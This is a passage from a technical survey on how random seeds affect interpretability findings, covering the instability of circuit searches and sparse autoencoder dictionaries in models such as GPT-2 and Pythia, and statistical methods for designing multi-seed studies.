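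A sharp cutoff probably contributes to the instability. If two edges have nearly the same score and only one is above the cutoff, a small change in the prompts can swap them. But the choice of settings made a bigger difference than this would suggest. On a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has to complete a year with a later one, seven variants of the method gave circuits of 10 to 33 edges. Two of these had Jaccard indices of only 0.086 and 0.098 with the most typical circuit, although their error was about the same.

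On the name task, the same model's circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and an error of at least 0.69. They disagreed with the full model on most prompts, so their differences reflect a failed search more than how the model handles names. Circuits in GPT-2 were more accurate and more stable. Stability doesn't guarantee quality, though. When Méloux and colleagues replaced the corrupted prompts with random noise, large amounts of noise made the circuits more consistent, but they performed poorly.

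The prompts can also change the circuit in a more systematic way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work in which different sentence templates for the name task led to consistently different circuits in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. A researcher who compares two seeds should therefore use the same prompts for both.

### Several adequate circuits in one model

Even an exhaustive search with no randomness can leave several explanations of the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR, then tested every possible subnetwork by itself. They found 85 that solved the task perfectly. On average, each of these had 535.8 ways to read its neurons as logic gates whose values fit together.

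The same neuron can be read as different logic gates, depending on where the line between "off" and "on" is drawn. A neuron that outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four XOR inputs acts as an OR gate if "on" means at least 1, and as an AND gate if it means 2. Later neurons rule out some of these readings, because a combination of readings across neurons is valid only if it still leads to the right answer. In a network with spare neurons, many combinations are valid.

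The team also started with two logical formulas for XOR and searched for neurons that behaved as each formula described. They swapped the neurons' activity between inputs and required the output to change exactly as the formula predicted. Both formulas passed, with 159 successful ways of matching them to neurons in total, so even this strict causal test did not single out one algorithm.

The median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the number of neurons in each hidden layer increased from two to five. Training a network on more logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number, presumably because fewer neurons were spare. These totals overstate the number of distinct explanations because two circuits that differ by a single connection count separately, but the competing formulas for XOR are different algorithms by any standard.

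Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same ambiguity in GPT-2. They used a search that learns which edges to keep by gradient descent and requires the resulting circuit to do the task while all other edges carry zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with an added penalty for reusing its edges:

overlap penalty = (1/|E|)·Σ pₑ, summed over the edges e in the first circuit,

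where |E| is the total number of edges and pₑ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the search becomes more inclined to keep edge e. On the name task, this gave one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both chose the right name every time, and they had only 96 edges in common, a Jaccard index of 4.1%.

Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance. GPT-2 has about 32,500 edges in this graph, so two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. The real circuits share twice as many, but that is still a small fraction of the edges in either one. As they compared more circuits, up to 20, the number of edges common to all of them fell steadily. They also found a circuit with just three edges, and the search could still find other good circuits after they removed any one of the three.

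It is less certain that the full model uses all of these circuits. When the researchers removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between the two names, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. If the 96 missing edges caused the failure, the two circuits share an important part. If edges outside the second circuit interfered with it, its success in isolation is a poor guide to what it does inside the full model. A search over so many combinations may also assemble a working circuit that plays little part in the model's ordinary use. Méloux and colleagues cite earlier evidence that researchers can find incompatible circuits even in networks with random behaviour.

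### Mistaking the search for the seed

The circuits that EAP-IG finds can vary even when the model stays the same. Méloux and colleagues bootstrapped the prompts while keeping each model fixed, and the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. Suppose a researcher trains a language model twice from different initial weights, runs EAP-IG once on each model, matches up their heads, and gets a Jaccard index of 0.56. This doesn't show that the initial weights changed the circuit, because the researcher might have seen the same result if retraining had made no difference.

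The experiment still needs repeated circuit searches within each model to show how much the results vary without retraining. If circuits from the same model have an average overlap index of 0.80 and circuits from different models average 0.40, retraining has probably changed something. If both averages are 0.56, the experiment has found no effect of the seed. Researchers also have to match heads correctly between models, or identical circuits could seem to have almost nothing in common.

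Repeating the search doesn't fully solve the problem when a model contains several adequate circuits. A search might reliably return one circuit for the first model and another for the second, although both models contain both. To check, the researcher could search the second model for a circuit that overlaps as much as possible with the first model's, by turning the overlap penalty from *All Circuits Lead to Rome* into a reward. If that circuit also does the task well, the original difference was at least partly due to which circuit the search happened to find.

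High overlap can also mislead. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for six tasks in the same model. When EAP-IG was applied to whole components in the Gemma-2 models, the circuits for any two tasks had a Jaccard index between 0.62 and 1.00, and those for Boolean logic and the name task were identical. An index of 0.7 between two seeds would be weak evidence of a shared circuit for names, because the shared components might be ones the models use for nearly every task. Comparing the name circuit in one seed with circuits for other tasks in the other seed would show how much of the overlap is specific to names.

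### The same algorithm with different heads

A circuit's parts can change while the algorithm it carries out stays the same. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training, using four tasks that included names and years. They compared training stages and model sizes, not seeds, so their study applies to retraining with a new seed only by analogy.

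In Pythia-160M, individual attention heads changed function during training. Head 6 of layer 4 began copying names to the output after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences, such as from 11 to 12, stopped doing so just as a head in another layer became better at it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly the same throughout.

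To check whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the fully trained model solves the name task. Given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", some heads detect that John occurs twice. A second group uses this to steer attention away from John. A third group copies the remaining name, Mary, to the output, while related heads lower the probability of the repeated name.

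For each step, the team disabled the responsible heads and divided the effect on the output by the effect of disabling every head that could have influenced that step. A score of 100% would mean that the responsible heads accounted for the whole effect. Once the circuit had formed, the scores remained stable, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. The larger models had similar scores, with small differences. For instance, Pythia-160M did not use one type of head that the others used to detect repeated names.

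This is good evidence that the three steps persist, but other parts of the mechanism may still have changed. The team identified the steps at the end of training and then looked for them earlier, so they could have missed a different mechanism that contributed to the result only temporarily. They also used EAP-IG to find the circuits, with only 70 prompts for the name task, so some of the turnover in the circuits' components may come from the method. This is less likely to have affected the scores for the three steps, because the team obtained them by disabling heads directly.

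The agreement may also depend on the Pythia models all sharing an architecture and training data. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) examines models with about a billion parameters from two architecture families and two training pipelines. It screens each model for heads with a characteristic attention pattern, then removes those heads to see whether the task depends on them. Three models solved the name task almost perfectly, but the type of head that mattered most differed from model to model. The paper recommends reusing the procedure on a new model but working out the circuit from scratch.

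Two copies of a Pythia model trained with different seeds are more alike than any of the pairs in either study, which makes it plausible that they share an algorithm but doesn't establish it. Researchers have already retrained Pythia-160M with several seeds, so they could check this directly by applying the three-step test to each retrained model and seeing whether the scores stay as high as they did throughout one training run.

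## Why sparse autoencoders give different dictionaries from the same model

Like a circuit search, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can give different answers for one fixed model. SAEs are widely used to split a model's activity into features that researchers can label one at a time. An SAE is itself a neural network, and its training starts from random weights set by a seed. When researchers train two SAEs on the same language model with different seeds, the seeds affect only the SAEs, so a disagreement between them doesn't mean that the model has changed. Even a feature that every SAE finds in one copy of GPT-2 may be missing from a copy trained from new initial weights.

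### From activity to latents

An SAE takes the model's activity at one place in the network for one token, a list h of d numbers, and computes

z = σ(E·h + e)

ĥ = D·z + b

The list z has one entry for each latent, and there are usually many times more latents than d. Row i of the encoder E is the direction that detects latent i. Column i of the decoder D is the direction that this latent adds to the reconstruction ĥ. Training adjusts E, D and the biases e and b to reduce

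‖h − ĥ‖² + α·(penalty on z).

Without a restriction, most latents could be active at once and none would be easy to label. The ReLU variant uses ReLU for σ and adds an L1 penalty, which is α times the sum of the entries of z. The TopK variant keeps the k largest entries of E·h + e, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. If E·h + e is (3, 1.2, 0.4, −2), ReLU gives (3, 1.2, 0.4, 0) with a penalty of 4.6α, while TopK with k = 2 gives (3, 1.2, 0, 0).

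The L1 penalty makes the reconstruction less accurate. If one latent with output z has to reproduce an activity of size x, the loss (x − z)² + αz is smallest at z = x − α/2, so the output is always a little too small.

Most recipes also keep every column of D at length 1. Otherwise training could halve a latent's activity and double its column, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The constraint fixes the scale of the latents but not their order.

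### Thirty per cent in common

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, using different initial weights but the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The SAEs shared only 42% of their latents under the strict test described earlier, which matches latents by both encoder and decoder directions. The figure was 30% for SAEs with 131,072 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B.

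They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each new run, only 0.58⁸, or 1.3%, would have gone unmatched in all eight. So the 42% is an average over latents that recur in nearly every run and latents that hardly ever recur. The most frequently active latents tended to recur in all the SAEs and the least frequently active in none, though the relationship was less regular in between.

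Adding latents or raising k lowered the overlap between seeds, while longer training increased it. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. These effects help explain why earlier studies, which used ReLU and smaller dictionaries, had found more than 90% of latents in common. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the many local optima of the SAE's loss. They suspect that TopK makes the disagreement worse because a tiny change in the weights can abruptly replace one active latent with another.

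A shared seed can also make latents from different SAEs match, which can be mistaken for a finding about the model. Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs for the layers of Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models, and other researchers had used it to match latents between neighbouring layers. The DeepMind interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose, in personal communication, that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. Latents with the same number in different SAEs would then have started out pointing in the same direction, and some may match across layers only because neither moved far during training. Paulo and Belrose think the published matches probably depend on the shared seed.

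The shared seed is unlikely to explain all such matches. When Gerasimov and colleagues matched latents between neighbouring layers of GPT-2, most matches involved latents that nearly every seed finds, and those can be explained without a shared seed.

### How often a latent comes back

A match rate describes a whole dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues wanted a number for each latent, so they trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. All 96 saw the same billion tokens in the same order, and only their initial weights differed. The team took one SAE as the anchor and estimated each latent's reappearance probability as

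p̂ = (number of other SAEs with a matching latent) / 95,

where a match is a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if p̂ was at least 0.95, which means a match in 91 or more of the other SAEs, and unstable if p̂ was at most 0.05, which means four or fewer.

By this definition, 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues also report 45% and 8% for the same layer and dictionary size in a second table, and don't explain the difference. The average p̂ was about 0.75, which is also the average match rate between the anchor and another SAE. That is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but Gerasimov and colleagues used a looser test, a smaller dictionary and a different model.

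The team varied the amount of training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. With more training, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share kept growing, but more and more slowly.

An SAE trained on little data can reconstruct well even though its dictionary would still change a lot with more data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Across their SAEs, reconstruction was already close to the reference at these sample sizes. They varied the data rather than the seed itself, but their result means that good reconstruction is no evidence that a second run would find the same latents.

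### What the unstable latents do

Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues also had a language model describe what each latent responded to. Among latents with reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. For example, one unstable latent responded to words beginning with "Tor", and one stable latent responded to "no longer" and related negations. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from the descriptions alone with 88% accuracy, on a test set of 50 stable and 50 unstable latents.

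To find out how much the latents matter, the team set randomly chosen ones to zero and measured the explained variance, the share of the variation in the model's activity that the SAE still reproduces. They also put the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Because unstable latents are active less often, the team removed four of them for every stable one. They repeated each test with ten random selections, and also ran the tests with the reconstruction restored to its original length, to check whether the damage came only from shortening it.

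Removing unstable latents barely changed the explained variance and only slightly worsened the predictions. Removing a quarter as many stable latents did much more harm. Stable latents are active about 2.4 times as often, but the team removed four times as many unstable ones, so rarity alone doesn't explain the result. The team removed latents in random groups and averaged the effects over ordinary text, so a few unstable latents could still matter a great deal on the rare inputs where they are active.

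The weak effect may also be part of why the dictionaries differ. If a latent's direction hardly affects the reconstruction error, minimizing that error during training hardly constrains the direction.

### Latents that are fixed only up to a mixture

Suppose that part of the model's activity lies in a plane, and that an SAE has four latents for it, pointing east, north, west and south. Any point in the plane is a sum of positive multiples of at most two of them. This is still true if we turn all four by 45 degrees. A TopK SAE that allows two active latents can therefore reconstruct every point perfectly with either set. Its loss is the same for both, so the initial weights can determine which set it learns.

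An L1 penalty can favor one set of latents over the other. If the activity always points exactly east, north, west or south with size 1, the first set needs one latent with a value of 1. The turned set needs two with values of 0.71, which raises the penalty from α to 1.41α. A TopK SAE with only one active latent would also have to use the first set. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that the unstable share rose from 5.3% to 11.8% as k went from 32 to 80. But if the activity is spread evenly around a circle, the average penalty is about 1.27α however we turn the latents, and neither L1 nor TopK favors either set.

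More data wouldn't help in that last case. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the data grows, an SAE trained on a random part of it ends up with the same latents as one trained on all of it, but only under certain conditions. One is that all the best dictionaries contain the same directions, in any order, which isn't true for the circle. Another is that training gets close to the best solution.

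To see whether the real unstable latents behave like this, Gerasimov and colleagues first estimated how many dimensions they span. They used the effective rank,

exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ),

where pₖ is the share of the k-th singular value in the total. If a set of latents uses m perpendicular directions equally, its effective rank is m. In sets of equal size, the unstable latents had an effective rank of 450 to 500, depending on the cutoff, compared with about 620 for the stable ones, in a space of 768 dimensions.

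The main directions of the unstable latents in one SAE also accounted well for the unstable latents of other SAEs. This is the team's central evidence that the subspaces are reproducible even though the latents in them aren't. However, some of the agreement is expected by chance, because a subspace of 500 dimensions out of 768 contains, on average, 65% of the squared length of a random direction. The result is more convincing for smaller numbers of directions, where chance overlap is low.

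A second test doesn't depend on that baseline. The team trained a linear classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions in one SAE, then applied it to another. The classifier did almost as well on the second SAE, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 0.7. Labelling every latent unstable would score about 0.2. So unstable latents tend to lie in the same region of the space whatever the seed.

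The synthetic experiment described earlier, in which 20 of the 100 features lay in a single plane, shows that this mechanism alone can cause instability. Each synthetic activation was the sum of eight features in a 32-dimensional space. Most latents for the plane did not reappear across seeds, but the subspaces they spanned were more similar than expected by chance.

The 20 true features had also left a trace in the SAE's errors. Take an input with one feature g from the plane, and suppose that the SAE gets the ordinary features right but uses a wrong latent ĝ for this one. Then

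h − ĥ + ĝ ≈ g,

because the ordinary features cancel and the error makes up the difference between ĝ and g. When Gerasimov and colleagues computed this for inputs with exactly one active unstable latent and sorted the results into clusters, the cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the SAE's own latents had been. This works as a diagnosis but not yet as a repair. It requires knowing how many features to look for, and an SAE rebuilt with the corrected directions didn't reconstruct any better.

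Gerasimov and colleagues say that this does not prove that every unstable latent in a real language model arises this way. The synthetic model shows that a low-dimensional subspace is enough to cause instability, and the measurements on GPT-2 are consistent with such a subspace. A rare latent might also be unstable because it receives too little training, or because the dictionary has room for only some of the rare features. A plane is also much simpler than a region with an effective rank of several hundred.

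### More latents, smaller share

| Study | SAE trained on | Latents | Match rate between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | sentences from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model | 15 | 93.3% |
| Peng and colleagues | text embeddings from a Gemini model | 512 | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | same | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | same | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose | one layer of Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
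| Paulo and Belrose | one layer of Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% |

The smallest dictionary, in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026), has 15 latents, which sort the sentences a model writes while reasoning into types. When the SAE was trained with five seeds, 14 of the 15 latents had a match on average. The next three rows come from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026). Paulo and Belrose's test was stricter than the others because it required both the encoder and the decoder to agree, so the exact differences between studies mean little.

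Peng and colleagues' three rows are easier to compare, but they don't isolate the effect of size, because the first two dictionaries used k = 32 and the third used k = 64. Going from 512 to 4,096 latents with the same k lowered the match rate by only five points. The large drop came when size and k both changed, and Paulo and Belrose had found that a larger k reduces overlap by itself. The sparsity setting can matter more than the seed. When Peng and colleagues compared the 4,096-latent dictionary with one of the same size trained at k = 128, only 72.0% of latents matched.

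Larger dictionaries are more stable in some models but less stable in others. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the number of latents from 16,384 to 65,536, the share of unstable latents fell from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

Although the percentage of matching latents falls as dictionaries get larger, the number of matches rises. The two 32,768-latent dictionaries had 17,856 latents in common, five times as many as the two with 4,096. Paulo and Belrose concluded that SAEs seem to diverge as they get larger, while Peng and colleagues expect larger SAEs to recover a growing number of stable features. Both descriptions fit these numbers, since the number of shared latents can grow while the number of unshared latents grows faster.

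Peng and colleagues propose a theory of which features different dictionaries share. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed stock of "atomic" features, only a few of which are active on any input. Under further assumptions about the data and the sparsity setting, they prove that any SAE whose loss is close enough to the best possible must recover the most common atomic features, and that a larger SAE is guaranteed to recover more of them. Latents from a small dictionary should therefore reappear in every larger one. Of the 4,096 latents in a small dictionary, 72.6% had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 latents. With a new seed for the small dictionary, the figure was 72.7%.

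Common latents were also more likely to persist. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80 to 92% of the time. This agrees with Paulo and Belrose's finding that the rarest latents were the least likely to recur. A larger dictionary includes more of the rare features, for which the theory provides no guarantee.

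### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is a different type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents.

| Type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
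| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With about the same number of active latents, the ReLU SAE had almost no unstable latents but left 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for TopK. A less sparse ReLU SAE, with 91 active latents, reconstructed about as well as the TopK SAE with 32 and was still much more stable. HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of k, lies between ReLU and TopK.

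JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. With 93 active latents, it explained as much variance as TopK did with 80, and it had a third as many unstable latents. Of the types in the table, it improves stability with the smallest trade-off, although its share of stable latents was only about ten percentage points higher than TopK's.

Jedryszek and Crook kept TopK but added an L2 penalty on the SAE's weights. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds each. Without the penalty, fewer than 2% of latents were shared across seeds by the same strict test that Paulo and Belrose used. With it, about 35% of the surviving latents were shared, but only 1,699 of the 16,384 latents survived at k = 40. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to about 600.

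Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works largely by finding a suitable dictionary size. They didn't test this by training an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 latents. The starting figure of under 2% is also far below the 42% for Pythia-160M, so the penalty may have fixed an unusually unstable training setup.

The surviving latents were more useful for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the model's activity to change what it writes. The success rate rose from 6.3% without the penalty to 13.0% with it, counting only latents for which a language model had produced a valid description. All 300 sampled latents had one without the penalty, but only 185 did with it. If the other 115 were counted as failures, the rate with the penalty would be 8.0%.

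Archetypal dictionaries limit the seed's influence more directly by tying each latent to patterns derived from the training data. Fel and colleagues developed them for vision models, but Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction with them on text. They also tried giving more weight to errors in directions where the model's activity varies little, since unstable latents may lie there. This reduced instability but made ordinary reconstruction substantially worse.

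Their remedy was to pool latents from several SAEs. They considered the latents one at a time, adding each only if its cosine similarity with every latent already in the pool was below 0.7. Then they estimated how often each pooled latent reappeared, built a new SAE from the 16,384 most reproducible ones, and trained it briefly on about 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. On four standard tests, it did slightly better on two and slightly worse on the other two. An SAE built from the least reproducible latents did worse than one trained from random weights for equally long.

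Reconstruction didn't suffer, which is more interesting than the dictionary's stability because the latents were chosen to be stable. The method requires training extra SAEs, though a modest number was enough. During the brief final training, some latents drifted towards directions that other seeds rarely find. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that such directions help reconstruction. They note that they haven't shown that a single SAE could be equally stable without losing accuracy.

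### Stable and still wrong

All of these remedies make dictionaries agree, but dictionaries that agree can share the same error. Suppose a model has three perpendicular directions for pet, dog and cat, and its activity is always pet + dog or pet + cat. An SAE with two latents can reconstruct this perfectly by learning pet + dog as one latent and pet + cat as the other. Every seed that reaches the best solution will find these two latents, so the match rate will be 100%. But the SAE has no latent for pets in general, and a researcher might conclude that the model has no such feature.

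Peng and colleagues use this example to explain the mixtures, which they call molecules, in real SAEs. In their 4,096-latent dictionary, one latent responded to the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers. The 131,072-latent dictionary had a separate latent for each. In the smallest dictionary, a latent for words beginning with "a" covered 96% of "ab" words. The closest equivalent in a 2,048-latent dictionary covered only 24%, because another latent combined "a" with "ab". In the largest dictionary, coverage was 95%. The dip disappeared when the team allowed more active latents in the smaller dictionaries, so the sparsity setting probably caused it.

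They didn't test whether the same mixtures recur with new seeds. Many probably do, because 87% of latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries matched between seeds, and a mixture that lowers the loss does so for every seed. To detect an error that comes from a setting all the runs share, such as the dictionary size or k, a researcher has to change that setting, because adding seeds leaves it the same. An untrained model, a control described in the next section, can help detect another kind of shared error.

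Stability also doesn't show that the model uses a direction. Venhoff and colleagues had 15 very stable latents for types of reasoning, but they trained a separate set of directions to make a model reason in those ways. They did this because SAEs find directions that explain variance, which may not be the ones that cause behaviour. The masking test on GPT-2 is better evidence of use, but only for stable latents as a group.

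An unstable latent isn't necessarily an artefact. In the synthetic experiment, the 20 features in the plane were real by construction, but the SAEs failed to isolate them. Paulo and Belrose found a latent that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Given that description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the latent from passages that didn't with 86.5% accuracy. The latent's assigned match in a second SAE responded to fragments inside longer, often non-English words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might never have found the citation latent, and one who kept only shared latents would have discarded it.

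## How to design and analyse a study of many seeds

Training a second network is enough to show that a result can change with the seed. To find out how often it changes and which source of randomness changes it, a researcher needs a set of runs planned around the claim they want to make.

### Can occur, usually occurs, always occurs

"Networks learn this task by placing numbers on circles" could mean that at least one run ends that way, that most do, or that all do. One carefully analysed run is enough to show that this solution can occur. To claim that it usually occurs, a researcher has to estimate how often it occurs in runs chosen without regard to their results. A single exception refutes the claim that it always occurs. A long series of runs without exceptions can't prove that claim, but it limits how common exceptions can be.

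Reporting the best of many seeds shows only that a solution can occur. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of inputs and ask how closely it matches the set of inputs that activate one or more neurons of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Their theorems concern whether suitable neurons can exist, not whether training finds them. In the experiments that measured this match on artificial data, they trained every configuration with ten seeds and reported the best result. For a concept surrounded by other concepts, the match (F1 score, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.405 with one neuron to 0.887 with seven.

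Using the best seed is reasonable here, because one success proves that such neurons can exist. But someone who trains a single SAE should not expect a score of 0.887. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues give means and standard deviations over the ten seeds. They found that the seed can substantially affect the score, even with a single neuron, but that the overall trends also hold for the average run.

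The best score also improves with the number of attempts. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten is 1.54 above, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above. A method with 100 attempts would on average beat an identical method with five by more than a standard deviation, so a best score means little without the number of seeds.

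For the other two claims, the researcher should decide before training how to sort runs into solution types and what counts as a failed run. For example, most of the transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained failed their strict threshold for circular embeddings, so the share of Pizza networks among those that passed can differ greatly from the share among all the networks they trained.

### Separating initialisation from data order

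If one seed sets both the initial weights and the data order, it is impossible to tell which of them caused a difference between networks. A crossed design separates the two effects by using two random number generators with separate seeds and training every initialisation with every data order. Separate generators also keep changes to the network's size from altering the data order. If one generator supplies the weights and then the data order, adding a neuron shifts all the later draws, which changes the data order too.

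Suppose we train nine networks from three initialisations and three data orders, and measure the percentage of neurons that respond to a single feature. The numbers are invented.

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation A | 64 | 57 | 59 | 60 |
| Initialisation B | 52 | 48 | 44 | 48 |
| Initialisation C | 43 | 42 | 41 | 42 |
| Average | 53 | 49 | 48 | 50 |

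We can write each result as

y = mean + initialisation + order + remainder.

The mean score is 50. Initialisation A has an effect of 60 − 50 = 10, B has −2 and C has −8. The three orders have effects of 3, −1 and −2. For initialisation A with order 1, the mean and the two effects add up to 50 + 10 + 3 = 63. The network scored 64, so the remainder is 1. The other remainders are all 1 or −2.

To compare the sources, square the effects and add them up over all nine networks. This gives 504 for initialisation, 42 for order and 18 for the remainder. Three effects that must add up to zero contain only two independent values, and the nine remainders contain four, so we divide by 2, 2 and 4 to get 252, 21 and 4.5. The averages for the initialisations and orders still contain some of the remainder. Subtracting it, and dividing by the three networks behind each average, gives the variances:

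initialisation: (252 − 4.5)/3 = 82.5

order: (21 − 4.5)/3 = 5.5

remainder: 4.5

Initialisation accounts for 89% of the total, but this estimate is very rough because it is based on only three initialisations. Their averages have a standard deviation of 9.2, and if they follow a bell curve, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 5 to 58. With ten initialisations, the interval would run from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimated standard deviation, but a ten-by-ten table takes 100 runs.

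The remainder combines hardware noise with interaction, which means that an initialisation does unusually well or badly with a particular data order. One run per cell can't separate the two. If we train each cell twice with both seeds unchanged, only hardware noise can make the copies differ. If the copies are identical, the whole remainder is interaction. If the variance between copies is 4.0, interaction accounts for only about 0.5 of the 4.5 remainder.

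Changing one source at a time can't replace the crossed table, because it can't show whether particular starting weights favour a particular outcome or whether changing them merely reshuffles the outcomes. Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers disagreed about as much when only hardware noise varied as when the initial weights did. In networks that sensitive, any small change may produce a completely new random outcome. Initialisation A would then not favour any outcome, so in the crossed table the averages for A, B and C would be nearly equal and most of the variance would be in the remainder.

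Many interpretability results are categories or similarities between runs, not single scores. The same nine networks can be compared in 36 pairs, of which nine share an initialisation, nine share a data order and 18 share neither. If pairs with the same initialisation have clearly more features in common than pairs that share neither, the initial weights influence which features the networks learn.

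Published collections of models often vary both the initial weights and the data order, as PolyPythias does, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues changed only the initial weights of their SAEs. According to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), Dodge and colleagues concluded in 2020 that initialisation and data order contribute equally to the variation in a model's performance. That comparison concerned performance, so it doesn't settle which has more influence on features.

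### How many seeds are enough

Suppose five of 20 runs end in a particular solution type. The estimated share is 25%, but the true share could be quite different. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for an observed share p among n runs:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If a type appears in five of 20 runs, the interval for its frequency runs from about 11% to 47%. The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 6% to 44%, but it fails when a type never appears, because it gives an interval from 0 to 0. Quadrupling the number of runs roughly halves the interval's width, so 20 of 80 gives 17% to 35%. The whole interval should lie above 50% to support the claim that a type usually occurs. With 20 runs, the type must appear in at least 15 of them.

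A type that none of the 20 runs reached may still be fairly common. If it occurred in 14% of runs, 20 seeds would miss it about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so we can rule out only shares above 14% with 95% confidence. For n runs, this limit is approximately 3/n.

We can use the same reasoning to decide how many seeds to run. If a type occurs in a fraction q of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

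| Share of runs with the type | Seeds for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance that five seeds all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 3% |
| 25% | 11 | 24% |
| 10% | 29 | 59% |
| 5% | 59 | 77% |
| 1% | 299 | 95% |

A study with five seeds, a common choice, is more likely than not to miss a type that one run in ten produces. The table also applies to claims that something always occurs. If all 59 runs in a study agree, exceptions make up at most about 5% of runs, with 95% confidence.

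Comparing two settings requires even more runs. Suppose a type appears in five of 20 runs at one learning rate and in ten of 20 at another. If the learning rate made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 19% of the time. Detecting a true difference between 25% and 50% with 80% probability requires about 58 runs per setting.

### Neurons from one run are not independent

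The 2,000 neurons in a study of 20 networks with 100 neurons each are not independent observations. Neurons in the same network are trained on the same data in the same order and influence one another during training. In Ding and colleagues' networks, for instance, all the neurons in a network shared one embedding, so it would be wrong to count a hundred of them with frequency 17 as a hundred separate confirmations.

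We can estimate the loss of information from ρ, the correlation between neurons in the same run. With m neurons per run, the effective number of observations is the total number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 2,000 neurons from 20 runs, this is about 183 if ρ = 0.1 and 20, one for each run, if ρ = 1. Measuring more neurons per network improves our description of that network but adds little to what we know about other seeds, so the run should be the unit of analysis.

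Pairs of runs need the same caution. Twenty-five runs form 300 pairs, but each run belongs to 24 of them, so one unusual run affects 24 similarity scores. Gerasimov and colleagues measure the share of stable latents by comparing one SAE with the others. Because this share also depends on which SAE they choose, they repeated the calculation with five different choices to see how much it varied.

### Resampling runs and test examples together

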